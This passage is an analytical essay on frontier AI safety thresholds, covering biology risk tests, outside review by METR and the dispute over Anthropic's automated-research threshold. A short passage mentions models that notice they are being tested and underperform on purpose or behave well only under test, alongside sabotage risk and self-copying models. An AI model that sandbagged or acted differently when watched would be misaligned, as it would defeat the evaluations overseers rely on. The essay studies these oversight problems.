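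The speed test would come very late. At four weeks a generation, OpenAI could go through three generations in the three months or so it needed to confirm the pace. By then it might have the models that the threshold was supposed to prepare it for. The superhuman agent is meant to be the earlier sign, but OpenAI does not say how to recognise one, and the value of research can take months to become clear. "Generation" has no fixed size either, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a model that is better only at programming counts as a new generation.

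A better threshold would, like Anthropic's, apply at a smaller speed-up and count well-supported forecasts as well as observed results. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, and the doubling plausibly comes in large part from automation.

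To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to double the pace, because twice as much research work doesn't always produce twice the results.

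This threshold gives more lead time than OpenAI's, but it isn't easy to measure. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would progress without much help from AI, which gets harder as researchers use AI for everything. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to apply, and it revised the wording in April and July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company determined it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. It could not have made that determination so early under a rule that counted only observed results.

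Google DeepMind's lower level for AI research is closer to OpenAI's speed test. A model reaches this level once the company has used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model reaches the higher level if it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

### Capability, risk and computing power

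A developer or lawmaker could set a threshold on estimated risk instead of on an ability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 percent chance of success, which means one expected attack a decade. An AI model without safeguards raises the chance to 3 percent, or three expected attacks a decade. If filters block nine-tenths of the added risk, the expected number falls to 1.2 a decade.

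A capability threshold counts only the first increase. A risk threshold also counts the filters, so it measures something closer to what people care about. It gives developers credit for good safeguards and lets people compare the danger from weapons with the danger from cyberattacks. But nobody knows how many groups there are, what their chances are, or how well the filters work against people who keep trying. If there were a hundred groups instead of ten, every result would be ten times higher. A company could keep a model below the limit just by choosing a lower guess.

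The main reason to use capability as the trigger is that it is easier to test than risk. But companies still estimate risk when they decide what to do after a model crosses the threshold. Google DeepMind may release a model at a critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider whether other public models have the same ability with weaker protections. Considering those models partly undoes the benefit of the fixed comparison the company uses to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is a world without generative AI.

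OpenAI has a similar provision with tighter conditions. It may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

Lawmakers have relied more on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations are capable enough to warrant extra duties. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can usually work out the figure before training begins, and needs no expertise in biology to do so. Regulators can therefore identify the companies concerned in advance, which they cannot do with either of the other thresholds.

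A threshold set in computing operations becomes outdated as algorithms improve, though. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years. OpenAI also noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models and publish a framework, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

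### The case for deciding in advance

If-then commitments can win support from people with very different forecasts. Setting the threshold early also gives a company less reason to word it leniently, because the company doesn't yet have a valuable model that crosses it. Vague wording reduces this advantage somewhat, because the company still has to decide what "significantly" means once the model exists and customers are waiting for it.

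Written thresholds also give safety staff a reason to ask for money and people before the danger arrives. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did something like this in June 2025, when it set out plans for more testing and security as its models approached the High level in biology. Anthropic says one success of its policy was the pressure it put on the company to finish difficult work. Both companies are assessing themselves, but a deadline that management has already accepted would be useful to section heads in any large organisation.

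Another argument for thresholds is that they require safeguards only for models dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models in training and testing uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Using it on a model that could not break into anything would be wasteful. Google DeepMind makes a similar trade-off when it recommends only moderate security for models that can greatly assist cyberattacks, because it thinks that automated defences would help and that stricter security would slow innovation too much. That judgement could be wrong, but the company has published it, so others can dispute it.

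Publication gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. For example, the 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of about 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

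The study graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so a low score does not show that its models are dangerous. The criteria also came from industries such as aviation, which had decades to develop their practices. But the gap between 35 and 52 percent is harder to excuse, because even the best-scoring company could have closed it by adopting what its competitors had already written. The most common omissions included a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear capability threshold for pausing development.

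## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Executives use evidence that their staff write up, and that outsiders sometimes review, to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The decision is difficult because the evidence often fits either answer.

### Why test results rarely settle the question

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives an unusually full account of the evidence behind one determination, about help with known biological weapons. It compares Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic sold with ordinary safeguards, to stronger models that had stricter ones. The report gives another model's result where one of the main models was not tested or the other model did better.

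| Test | Ordinary safeguards | Stricter safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning exercise (people with only the internet scored 25%) | 42% (Sonnet 4) | 63% (Opus 4) |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm (Sonnet 4) | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, with critical errors remaining (Opus 4) |
| Two longer tasks (warning level 0.8) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) and 0.64 (Sonnet 4) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.91 (Opus 4.6) |
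| Virology questions with images (human experts scored 22%) | 40% (Sonnet 3.7) | 48% (Opus 4.6) |

In the planning exercise, some participants had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Consultants from Deloitte graded their plans. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the internet group's score, and people using Opus 4 reached 2.53 times. But their average score had a margin of 13 points either way. Even if the internet group's score was exact, the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, so nobody could be confident that the model was below the threshold.

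Every model in the comparison beat the human experts on the virology questions, including models that Anthropic considers low-risk. When almost every new model passes a test, the test is saturated and no longer helps separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Passing is also weak evidence that a model can give practical help. Every participant who used Opus 4 in the planning exercise still made critical errors, even though the model could answer many biology questions.

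Developers rely heavily on questions with fixed answers, which a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Developers use them partly because anyone can compare the scores over time and between companies. But no set of questions covers the months of practical work that a real attempt to make a biological weapon would take.

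A low score can understate a model's ability if the testers haven't drawn all of it out. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but someone who runs it ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability.

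The problem recurred in a later decision about novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of that decision, estimates that Anthropic gave people two to ten times more resources than it gave the model on one design task. Most of the determination rested on human-run tests that fewer than ten experts may have carried out. The critique agrees with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but questions how much confidence the evidence deserves.

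A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, or behave well only because it has noticed the test. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its checks for dangerous goals. Zvi thinks it could undermine them much more, especially if a model really did have dangerous goals. Test awareness matters most for sabotage thresholds, where the model itself is the suspected threat. In biology, the more common explanation for a misleadingly low score is that the testers didn't try hard enough.

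### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic started building stricter protections before it had a model that needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the company's tests, but the company expected that near-future models might not pass so easily. It activated the new filters and security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

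*Activating ASL3 protections* states that Anthropic applied these protections to Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. The company's policy at the time required the stricter standard for any model that it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests cleared the model. The weaker Sonnet 4 stayed under ordinary safeguards because the company could make a good enough case that it was far enough below the threshold.

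Further tests did not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to make a strong case that it was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and called the results of that ambiguous too.

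The same month's risk report gave three reasons for the uncertainty. Nobody knows how skilled the likely attackers are. Experts disagree about how much practical know-how, as opposed to written knowledge, a weapon requires. And testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. More tests of the same kind would not solve any of these problems, which is why the company was about as uncertain after nine months of additional work as it had been before.

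### What the laboratory trial found

A laboratory trial addresses one of these questions directly by measuring whether AI helps beginners do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

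The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks were harmless but together represented skills a weapon-maker might need. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance as the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

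Only 4 people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The groups didn't differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the five tasks either. The clearest sign of a benefit was on one core task, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they didn't finish.

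The low success rates made the main result much less informative. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

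The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect when beginners used them, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. Its upper limit of 2.62 is also not comparable with Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, because the trial measured success at laboratory tasks, while the threshold applies to the quality of a written plan.

The trial could also have understated what AI can do for a determined person. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

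The trial began with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, but by the time its results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6. According to Zvi, the company's August 2026 risk report cited a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold improvement, which is also the trial's estimate for a typical task. An eight-week trial is not especially slow for medicine, but developers release models faster than researchers can recruit participants, run a trial and publish it, so the best evidence will usually be about a model that is no longer the strongest.

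Some specialists think the evidence of danger is already sufficient. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that companies create a false sense of security by putting too much weight on practical know-how and poor benchmarks. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry to build an explosive. The trial gives them some support, because one task thought to depend on hands-on experience was easier for beginners than the researchers expected. But very few people finished the full set of tasks, with or without AI. The case of one determined attacker is also weak evidence of how many others would succeed, although a single success could be catastrophic.

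### OpenAI and Google faced the same problem

OpenAI's view shifted at about the same time as Anthropic's. A December 2024 review of the research concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk, and cited an OpenAI exercise from earlier that year. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its own assessment by April 2025. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having reached the High level in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

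In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some weapons scenarios to reach its alert threshold, the warning level before the critical level. It treated this as a reason for extra safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the critical level. The alert threshold let Google DeepMind describe an uncertain result in its framework's own terms. OpenAI had to apply a label that its evidence didn't clearly support, and Anthropic had to explain that it was using safeguards for a level that its model might not have reached.

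The three companies made similar choices within a few months, which suggests that the ambiguity was not limited to Anthropic's tests. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the danger was real, because the companies use similar tests and often consult the same specialists, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

### Who has to prove what

A company can wait to act until it has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can reverse the burden of proof and act once it can no longer show that the model is safe. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, so the choice between them matters only when the evidence is ambiguous.

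To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has ten models over several years, and the evidence for each leaves a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. A company that waits for proof of danger can expect to release two dangerous models without protection. A company that requires proof of safety protects all ten and can expect eight of those to be false alarms. If protecting a model means a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one unprotected means a loss of 100, the cautious company loses 10 units in total and the other can expect to lose 200.

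Now suppose that the required response is a long pause in development, which costs 50 each time. The cautious company pays 500 to avoid an expected loss of 200, so it would do better to wait for stronger evidence. Written as a rule, a company should act when the probability of danger is greater than the cost of the response divided by the cost of the harm. That is 1 percent for the cheap protection and 50 percent for the pause. (This assumes that each response works perfectly and that someone can put a number on a catastrophe, neither of which is true.)

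Reversing the burden of proof worked in May 2025 partly because Anthropic had already built the filters, and tests before the launch suggested they would add only moderate computing costs. Anthropic could therefore turn on the protections before anyone knew whether they were necessary. Even a small chance of a disaster that could kill thousands of people justified the expense.

The false alarms do cause problems, and exempting legitimate users from the filters only partly solves them. Anthropic checks these users by hand, and by February 2026 it had agreed to up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company. Every exemption takes staff time and opens a small gap in the protection.

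Nobody can count the false alarms, because that would require showing which models were safe. The same difficulty makes precautionary safeguards hard to remove. After Opus 4, Anthropic required the stricter protections for any model whose general ability, as judged by automated tests, was similar or greater. It reserved its expensive planning exercise for weaker models that might still qualify for ordinary safeguards. In August 2026, more than a year after the first precautionary decision, the company was still "acting as though" its models had crossed the threshold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

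A cautious determination is also unlikely to persuade other people. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but it could report only that it wasn't sure, which it concedes made a weak case for action across the industry. A company can reasonably put filters on its own products because it cannot rule out a danger, but a government will usually want stronger evidence before it restricts everyone.

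A company can also decide to activate safeguards but fail to apply them to all of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological filters did not cover conversations with about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had decided to activate the safeguards as a precaution, but it did not notice this gap for eleven months.

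### Pressure on the people who decide

Anthropic's higher thresholds covered more advanced weapons work and automated AI research. According to Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 mainly to work on its policy, the safeguards for these levels were generally understood to include protection against theft by government hackers. The company thought its models might reach the thresholds in about two years, and he saw no plausible way to build that protection by then without pausing development or slowing it drastically.

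Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over the threshold could do great damage to the company. Karnofsky also thought it would achieve little for the public, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to slow down. He reports feeling enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to an unreasonable determination.

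Karnofsky was defending a policy change he had led, so he had a reason to emphasise the faults of the old rules. But his admission was also awkward for an Anthropic employee to make, and it fits the company's behaviour. Anthropic was willing to act on weak evidence in May 2025, when that meant adding filters and improving security, whereas the pressure Karnofsky describes arose when acting would have meant stopping work.

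Ambiguous evidence makes this pressure more dangerous. If a test result were clear, executives who wanted a different one would have to ignore it openly. But when the result is 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, with a wide margin of error, they can honestly choose the more convenient of two defensible readings, and may not notice that the consequences have influenced them.

Karnofsky expects staff to be more candid now that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a severe penalty. The August 2026 report provides some evidence for this, because in it the company disclosed that its filters had failed and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But neither admission required the company to stop anything, and its assessments may have become more honest partly because they now have fewer consequences.

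### Would outside reviewers remove the pressure?

An obvious response is to have people outside the company make the decision, or at least the final judgment of the evidence. Outside reviewers would not lose bonuses or equity if a model's release were delayed. Anthropic tried a version of this in its *Pilot risk report* (2025), which covered the risk of sabotage. It showed an internal team and METR the passages it withheld from the public and asked both to comment on whether withholding them was justified.

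METR (2026) later examined an unredacted report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally well presented. But when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low, it judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The reviewers were evidently free to disagree publicly with the company that had given them access.

But such reviews have not covered everything. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision found no sign that outsiders had checked the biological evidence before release, although Anthropic had shared a similar version of the model with outsiders to check for other dangers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's separate body of trustees has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and must approve the reviewers. Zvi says the trustees did not request one for the August report, and thinks they should next time.

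Karnofsky gives several reasons for moving slowly on outside review. A company can't easily respond in public when a reviewer criticises it unfairly on the basis of secret information. Anthropic's employees have many friends in the small world of AI safety, and may become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the reviews. Government agencies could be more independent, but he doubts they would want to comment publicly on one company. The difficulty of answering unfair criticism is more the company's problem than the public's. The personal and financial ties are a serious objection to letting a developer choose its own reviewers, but not to outside review in general.

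Independent reviewers would face the same unclear evidence. In the planning exercise, they would find the same margin of 13 points. They could demand more experts, better attempts to draw out the model's ability, or a new laboratory trial, but the trial might again finish after the company had released a stronger model. Reviewers would also be under some pressure if their answer could halt a company's main product, particularly if they needed that company's permission to see the next model.

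Reviewers can't easily solve the problem of thresholds that change. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind. Zvi objects that the new wording covers only whether AI can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to the same harm. A reviewer could confirm that a model is below the new threshold without considering whether the old one was better.

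Reviewers can do more if the company has to prove that a model is safe. When the evidence is ambiguous, a reviewer cannot say whether the model is dangerous, but can still conclude that the company has not shown it to be below the threshold. METR's finding about automated research was of this kind. It concerned the quality of Anthropic's argument, so METR did not have to prove that the risk was high.

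## The dispute over Anthropic's automated research threshold

METR's criticism concerned a threshold that Anthropic has reworded five times since 2023. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document that it had met the latest version, one day after saying that its newest model had not.

### How the threshold moved

The first version concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. That version did not mention research. The table draws on Anthropic's own log of changes to its policy.

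| Date | What would cross the line | Anthropic's reason for the wording | Easier or harder to cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model that can copy and sustain itself | To have some threshold while the company learned more about the threats | First version |
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development; self-copying now leads only to more tests and faster preparation | Self-copying at the level first considered did not call for stricter safeguards, while rapid AI progress could outpace testing | Harder for self-copying; the research threshold was an addition |
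| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research work, and "dramatic acceleration" | To clarify which levels need more protection than the company already had | About the same |
| February 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Part of a rewrite of the whole policy, with no separate reason in the log | Harder, because the entry-level test disappeared |
| April 2026 | A reworded version of the February test | To reflect the company's intent better | Unclear; Anthropic called the changes mostly clarifications |
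| July 2026 | Double the earlier pace of progress, plausibly because of AI | Steady or slowing progress should not count, even if it would be slower still without AI | Harder |

The largest change was to the amount of research work a model must be able to do. In 2025, a model would have reached the lower level by doing entry-level research work. Under the current policy, either a model must be able to replace every research scientist and engineer, or the pace of progress must double. In May 2025, Anthropic described the danger behind the old lower level mainly as sabotage by AI systems working inside the company. Sabotage now has its own threshold, so some protection against that danger remains. But the policy no longer has an early threshold for research speed, although Anthropic suggests in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, may be sensible.

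Apart from the addition in 2024, every change with a clear direction made the threshold harder to cross. This pattern would fit a company trying to escape its own rules, but it would also fit one that had guessed at its first thresholds and then found them too low, which is how Anthropic explains the 2023 version.

The timing of the July change makes it especially hard to judge. The change took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of July 15, when the pace of progress was already near the threshold. But people rarely argue about the exact wording of a rule until a case comes close to it.

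### What doubling the pace requires

Under the July wording, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress twice as fast as two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

Suppose a company's progress would have slowed to half its old pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI brought it back up. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before, so the company would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. A critic could reply that the company would still depend on AI for half of its progress, which is a good reason to watch the AI closely.

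The test measures progress by how many times it multiplies in a year, so doubling the pace squares the yearly growth. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year at the normal pace, which gives ninefold growth. Double that pace would give 81-fold growth rather than 18-fold, and one and a half times the pace would give 27-fold growth.

If computing power still only triples in this example, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Algorithms would need to improve 27-fold to bring the total to 81, achieving three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure of roughly 2.5 to 3 times the old pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

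Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much would be needed at the start of a doubling. She raises this to about ten times for October 2026, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

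This is close to what Anthropic's employees report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Other productivity measures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Staff could truthfully report working several times faster while the company remained well below the threshold.

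### From a staff survey to a figure of 1.97

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on a survey of how employees used the models. METR objected to the survey's framing, small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

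METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then corrected how it presented the survey. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case still relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

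By August, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure in public models too.

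Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the August report, which METR was allowed to read. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

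A company moving at twice its old pace makes two years of progress in 365 days, while one moving at 1.97 times its old pace takes about 371 days. In the policy's example, the slower pace means roughly 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5 times the old pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

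### METR's two verdicts

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A model can cross the threshold while posing a low risk because the threshold is meant to give early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

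METR released a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

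Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) accurately summarises the finding as "around twice as quickly" but leaves out the range.

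The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that the company never released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that people looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

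The threshold also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring still greater acceleration, so a one-time jump might not meet it. METR thought the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. But dprkay (2026), a commenter on the LessWrong forum, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted well.

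| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
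| dprkay's jump and faster trend | 1.63 after the jump |

The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how hard the test questions are, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Tests may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

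The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores across the industry began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Comparing the current pace with the years before that change would make the speedup look much larger. The July wording limits the choice by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained pace.

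The threshold also has a condition about cause, which is met if Anthropic finds it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. METR thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would easily meet the condition about cause but leave the doubling itself in doubt. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

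Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but it could not describe the evidence behind some of those conclusions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

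McCandlish's second reason deserves some weight. If the danger is that AI research will go too fast, publishing methods for speeding it up would be counterproductive. But the same argument would justify hiding the best evidence about any research threshold, and the company making the argument also benefits commercially from withholding the evidence. A government reviewer could see the evidence without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

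Even the full evidence might not settle the dispute. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it.

### Why the exact verdict matters so little

METR's overall judgement is centred on 2, so Anthropic is about as likely to have more than doubled its pace as not. The analysis of test scores gives a slightly lower probability, about 40 percent if errors are spread roughly as the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Doubts about the questions, the baseline or a one-time jump make that percentage unreliable.

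The risk changes very little at the threshold. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes two years of progress in about 12.6 months, and at 2.1 times in about 11.4. Either way, people preparing safeguards have about half the time they would once have had, and the five-week difference does not determine whether the situation is safe.

The width of the range matters much more. Two years of progress would take more than 18 months at 1.3 times the old pace, but eight months at 3 times. Someone planning a year-long security project would want to know which pace is closer to the truth. The threshold does not help, because paces of 2.1 and 3 times both cross it.

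Whether the acceleration will keep growing also matters more than the verdict. Cotra worries that faster research produces better models, which then speed up the research again. She argues that, on a naive extrapolation, this could lead to superintelligence within a year. METR's figures make this more plausible, but the trend covers only October 2025 to October 2026 and only tasks with clearly gradable answers. An AI that runs experiments ten times faster may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

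### Met, but not by the newest model

Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's statements changed within a few weeks, mostly in documents for its planned initial public offering, and Zinner compared the versions.

On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. At that point it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical document published with a model), Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from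 future models.

The last two statements are compatible. The system card is about one model, which Anthropic does not think is close to replacing its research staff. The November 10 determination is about the pace of progress across models, and the policy lets the company count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Cotra was judging the pace in October, and the researchers who leaned towards "not crossed" were judging where things stood in July. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

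Anthropic had a good reason to use a forecast. Test scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it has finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. But a forecast is harder to check than test scores, and Anthropic's filing did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when. The material METR could not publish also included forecasts for future models.

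Anthropic also had investors to consider, which makes its motives harder to judge. Yang (2026), reporting on the November 2 filing for readers of the Chinese news site DoNews, points out that the disclosures supported Anthropic's claim to a technical lead while warning of safety constraints that could slow its business. A doubling might alarm Anthropic's safety staff and still attract buyers of its shares. A company can also face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a document, so Anthropic had legal reasons to disclose a threshold it expected to meet, whatever its safety policy required.

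### Did the threshold fail?

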